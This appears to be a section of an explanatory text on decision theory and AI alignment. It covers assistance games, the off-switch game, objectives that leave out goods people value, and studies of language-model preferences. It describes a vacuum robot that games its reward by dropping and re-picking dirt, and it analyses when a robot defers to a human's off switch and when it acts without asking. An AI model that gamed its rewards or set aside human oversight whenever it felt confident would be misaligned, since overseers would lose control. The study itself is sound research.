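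The word "state" is confusing here because it means different things in reinforcement learning and in Savage's framework. In reinforcement learning, it means the current situation, such as the positions of a robot vacuum cleaner and the dirt. The robot changes this state whenever it moves, but a decision maker cannot change a state in Savage's sense.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the robot might meet. Once the robot has a policy, what happens depends on things it doesn't control, such as where it starts and how the room would respond to each action at each step, for example whether its wheels would slip on the rug. A full description of these things is a state in Savage's sense. The policy and the state together determine a trajectory, which is the complete sequence of situations and actions.

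| Savage | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| act | policy |
| state | starting situation, and how the world would respond to every action |
| consequence | trajectory |
| utility | sum of the rewards along the trajectory |

Researchers usually give the probability of each next situation, given the current one and the action, instead of listing Savage's states. Mirrlees took the same shortcut when he gave the probability of each level of output for a given level of effort.

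Adding up rewards can produce a very different utility function from the one the designer intended. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Suppose the reward is 1 for each piece, the room has three pieces, and the robot has 20 steps, each long enough to pick up or drop one piece. A robot that cleans the room and stops gets a total reward of 3. If it instead uses the remaining steps to keep dropping a piece and picking it up again, it gets 11.

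### Putting the principal's utility into the state

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the problem with the vacuum cleaner as missing information, rather than as a rival utility function v. In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a human and a robot both act and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants and which only she knows. Chance fixes θ at the start, so for the robot it is part of the state in Savage's sense. If the robot learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some, but it isn't meant to acquire her tastes and want coffee itself.

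In one of their examples, the human makes two office supplies and the robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. It initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the true value is 0.52. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If the robot would take one of each to mean that she values the two about equally, she does better to make one of each. Her own items are then worth 1, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

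It can be worthwhile for the human to do her own part slightly worse in order to teach the robot, but only if the robot interprets her correctly. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the robot should learn from one action depends on her entire policy. Making one of each is informative only because she would have made two paperclips if θ had been 0.9.

### The off switch

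*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues 2016), the best-known application, models a robot that a human can switch off. The robot can carry out a plan at once, propose it and let the human decide, or switch itself off. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and she knows which value it has.

| Robot's choice | Plan is good (0.6) | Plan is bad (0.4) | Expected utility |
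|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Let her decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does best by letting the human decide, because she vetoes the plan only when it is bad. So the robot has no reason to disable the switch, even though it expects the plan to do some good.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Letting her decide is then worth

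0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot thinks the plan is good with some other probability p of at least 0.5, letting her decide is worth 10(p − e) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). It should therefore defer only if e is below 1 − p. In other words, she must be wrong about the plan less often than the robot would be.

This makes the result more fragile than it first appears. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan should defer only to someone who errs less than one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot can also be sure of itself and wrong. If it gives probability zero to what the human really wants, no amount of evidence will correct it. Making the robot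 more uncertain than the evidence warrants also has a drawback, because it then does less for the people it serves.

Putting θ into the state also makes utility depend on the state, which brings back Mr Smith's problem. A robot that considers good and bad plans equally likely, but values them at +12 and −8, makes the same choices as the one above at every error rate. So a designer has to decide both how likely each θ is and how a unit of utility under one θ compares with a unit under another.

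In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

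| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the human should refuse with version 1.0 and agree with version 2.0, for an average utility of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing, the best arrangement sometimes has the assistant act without asking her. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself, for an average of 2. Giving her only some of the missing information is less reliable, since Garber and colleagues find cases in which giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

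The human may not have a single utility function for the robot to learn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows her to find some options incomparable, perhaps because she has several utility functions in mind. This resembles the unsettled differences that Levi studied in groups, except that the conflict is within one person.

The larger recent advance is practical. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the goal quickly becomes intractable. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They tested it on houses it hadn't seen, paired with a program that imitated a human player.

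| Player | Share of house completed | Actions by the simulated human |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 70.8% | 200 |
| With an assistant trained by a standard method | 71.6% | 203 |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 |

Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. In one case it built walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. This is how a correction should work according to the theory. But every goal in the experiment was an arrangement of blocks that the assistant could in principle represent, and what a person wants from life is much harder to represent than a house.

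### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a robot whose objective covers only some of the things a person cares about. By Joyce's test, the robot's consequences are described too coarsely for that person.

Suppose a person has 10 units of some resource to divide between two goods, and she values x units of the first and y units of the second at √x + √y. She starts with (4, 4), so two units are unused. A robot acting for her has an objective that depends only on x. To increase x, it might first use the two spare units and then take units from the second good.

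| (x, y) | Value to her |
|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4.00 |
| (6, 4) | 4.45 |
| (8, 2) | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 4.00 |
| (10, 0) | 3.16 |

The robot improves things at first, which may encourage her to leave it running, but it eventually takes everything from y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this always happens to goods omitted from the robot's score if the process settles down. If any y were left, moving a little of it to x would raise the score, so the process wouldn't have finished.

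Losing all of y would not harm her if she valued the goods at x + y, since moving from (4, 4) to (10, 0) would then raise her utility from 8 to 10. The harm comes from diminishing returns, which make the last unit of y worth more to her than the tenth unit of x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition for unlimited harm. Roughly, the omitted good must be able to fall far enough, and no attainable amount of the other goods can make up for the loss. In the example, the harm is limited because y can't fall below zero.

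Mathematically, this robot has a different utility function from the human's, v = √x, which gives y no weight. The model shows how such a function can arise without anybody wanting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the human can benefit if she keeps revising the objective as the allocation changes. For example, she could tell the robot to stop increasing x once the allocation reaches (6, 4).

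To do so, she has to notice that y is about to fall. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that designers should therefore limit how hard such systems optimise. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.) *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite list of measured qualities must put too little effort into the qualities missing from the list. This problem is familiar to employers, since a repairman paid only by the number of machines he services has little reason to service them well.

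### Do language models have utility functions?

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) claims that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, has no desires of its own. If so, misalignment arises only because designers can't write down the right objective. This is less clear for language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and human feedback and may acquire preferences that nobody chose.

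Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility function to the answers. It gives every outcome an average utility and a variance, and predicts that a model will choose x over y with probability

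Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is the average, σ² is the variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better outcome about 76% of the time.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle like Herb's preferences among car shares, compared with the quarter that random answers would produce. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have value systems "in a meaningful sense", including some troubling ones that place AI systems above people.

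The low rate of cycles shows only that the models rank outcomes consistently. A ranking doesn't determine which act an agent will choose, since Rosa and Mei ranked all six breakfasts alike and still chose different acts. The fitted function also contains distances between outcomes, but these come from how reliably a model picks one outcome over the other. Savage's distances come from choices between gambles, so the two needn't match. Mazeika and colleagues test agreement with expected utility as a separate property.

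They also asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers. This is sensible, but it makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent between all the options. A choice that depends on the order of the options is like a patient's choice that depends on whether the same outcomes are described in terms of survival or death. Averaging can therefore hide the kind of inconsistency that Savage's theory rules out.

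Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings affect anything else. They first repeated the measurement on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. In the prompt, they promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without being told which entry was written for the high-ranked outcome.

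| Comparison | Share of wins for the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The models could clearly write better, because urging them to do so improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The promised outcomes also had some effect, since harmful ones made the models' work worse.

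An expected utility maximiser that believed the promise, and could write better without losing any utility, would do so for any outcome it preferred, however slightly. Either the models don't maximise the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman measured, or they don't believe the promise, or extra effort lowers their utility. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations, because it is hard to tell beliefs from values. It also included small models such as Qwen3.5 9B, so the largest systems might behave differently. Still, it is good evidence against inferring a motive from a ranking. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had little clear effect on how well they performed tasks.

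Whether a model's judgments are coherent may depend on the question it is asked. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models on applying a person's stated preferences to flights, apartments and hotels with listed prices. To count as coherent in this test, judgments must give each item a fixed dollar value and treat an offer as worth that value minus its price. No single set of dollar values fitted the answers, and the disagreement was greatest between different types of question. The models were judging on somebody else's behalf, so these results don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. They matter more for delegation, though, because a travel assistant needs to apply its user's utilities, whatever its own may be. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) proposes another check, which varies how intense each outcome is and tests whether a model's preferences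 change in step.

Whether a language model has a utility function therefore depends partly on what one thinks a utility function is. If it only summarises a set of choices, the models tested in *Utility Engineering* have one for the choices they made there, and perhaps a different one for other tasks. A realist expects a utility function to explain behaviour beyond those choices, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

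### Is an ideal agent the easy case?

Herrmann and colleagues argue that their theorem about expected utility maximisers is relevant to language models even if language models aren't such agents, because their results set a lower bound on the difficulty of alignment. If delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment even with a rational agent whose workings are transparent, they argue, alignment can only be harder with an opaque and irrational one.

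This is mostly right when a principal delegates every decision. If an agent's preferences form a cycle, a principal with transitive preferences must disagree with it about at least one pair of options, so she can't safely let it make every choice. An incoherent agent is also harder to predict, because its behaviour in one setting reveals less about its behaviour in another.

There is an exception. As the coin example showed, a principal can sometimes delegate everything to an agent that is unsure of its own beliefs, even though the two would disagree about particular bets. The agent's uncertainty about its beliefs is a departure from the ideal, but it makes the requirement weaker.

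The claim fails more clearly if "difficulty" means how much harm a misaligned agent does. A poor optimiser that stops at (6, 4) leaves the human better off than she began, while a perfect one with the same objective goes on to (10, 0). *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise argues that highly capable agents with the wrong objective can do worse than limited ones. A language model that ranks some nationalities above others but never acts on the ranking is less dangerous than an ideal agent with the same utilities. A robot that defers out of habit, without calculating whether it should, will accept a veto from someone who errs 2% of the time even when it is 99% sure of its plan, whereas an ideal robot won't.

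Herrmann and colleagues' results are therefore a reasonable guide to what would justify complete trust, but a much weaker guide to how badly things will go when that trust isn't justified.

### Whose utility counts

The discussion so far has assumed one principal, but a company designs an AI system, many people use it, and its decisions affect others who neither design nor use it. Thoma has argued that an artificial agent might act for either its individual user or the designer who deploys it everywhere, and that these two may reasonably want it to take different attitudes to risk.

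The designer and the users can disagree even if the designer is no bolder than they are. Suppose 1,000 people each use a financial assistant, which can either earn a user $1 for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of $3 or nothing. Everyone, including the designer, is cautious in Buchak's sense, with r(p) = p², and utility equals money. Each user values the gamble at 0.5² × $3 = $0.75, so she prefers the certain dollar.

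Suppose the designer has the same attitude to risk but cares about the users' total. If the gambles are independent, taking all of them yields about $1,500, give or take $47. This is almost certain to exceed the $1,000 from playing safe, and even a designer this cautious values the gambles at about 1,473. So the designer wants the assistant to gamble, even though every user wants it to play safe. If all the gambles depend on the same event, such as a rise in the stock market, the designer also prefers to play safe, because gambling then gives an even chance of $3,000 or nothing, which the designer values at only 750.

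The designer's policy almost certainly makes the users richer in total, but it leaves about half of them with nothing. If the assistant is supposed to act for each user, this seems a good reason to choose the safe option unless she agrees to the gamble. The designer's view is more convincing when the same person faces many such gambles, because she herself then gets most of the benefit of averaging.

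*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues more generally that a system can be aligned only to some degree, and only with particular principals. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", such as developers, regulators and users, from "stakeholders", who include everyone the system affects. In his main example, police use a program to predict where crime will happen. The program learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have been, so it sends more police to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. The additional arrests that follow appear to confirm the prediction. The residents are harmed but have the least say in correcting the program.

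LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as systems become more general, operate in more settings and affect more kinds of people. He offers this as a hypothesis, and it is plausible. He contrasts such systems with AlphaFold, a program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because its objective is precise and few people have a direct stake in it. He is less convincing when he argues that aligning AI with "the values of humanity" is impossible because people share so few specific values. A system could serve a compromise, such as a weighted average of people's utilities. But people's preferences don't determine the weights, which supports his conclusion that somebody has to settle them by a political or institutional process, not by engineering alone.

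People may also misrepresent what they want if a system will weigh it against what others want. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that watches several people choose and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Each person has some reason to choose misleadingly, so that the robot will favour her. But to do this she has to choose options she likes less, and she receives those options herself. The paper examines how far this keeps people honest. It should work best when a person would lose a lot by choosing misleadingly, compared with what she could gain from the robot's later decisions. The protection is much weaker if the system makes thousands of decisions after a short demonstration.
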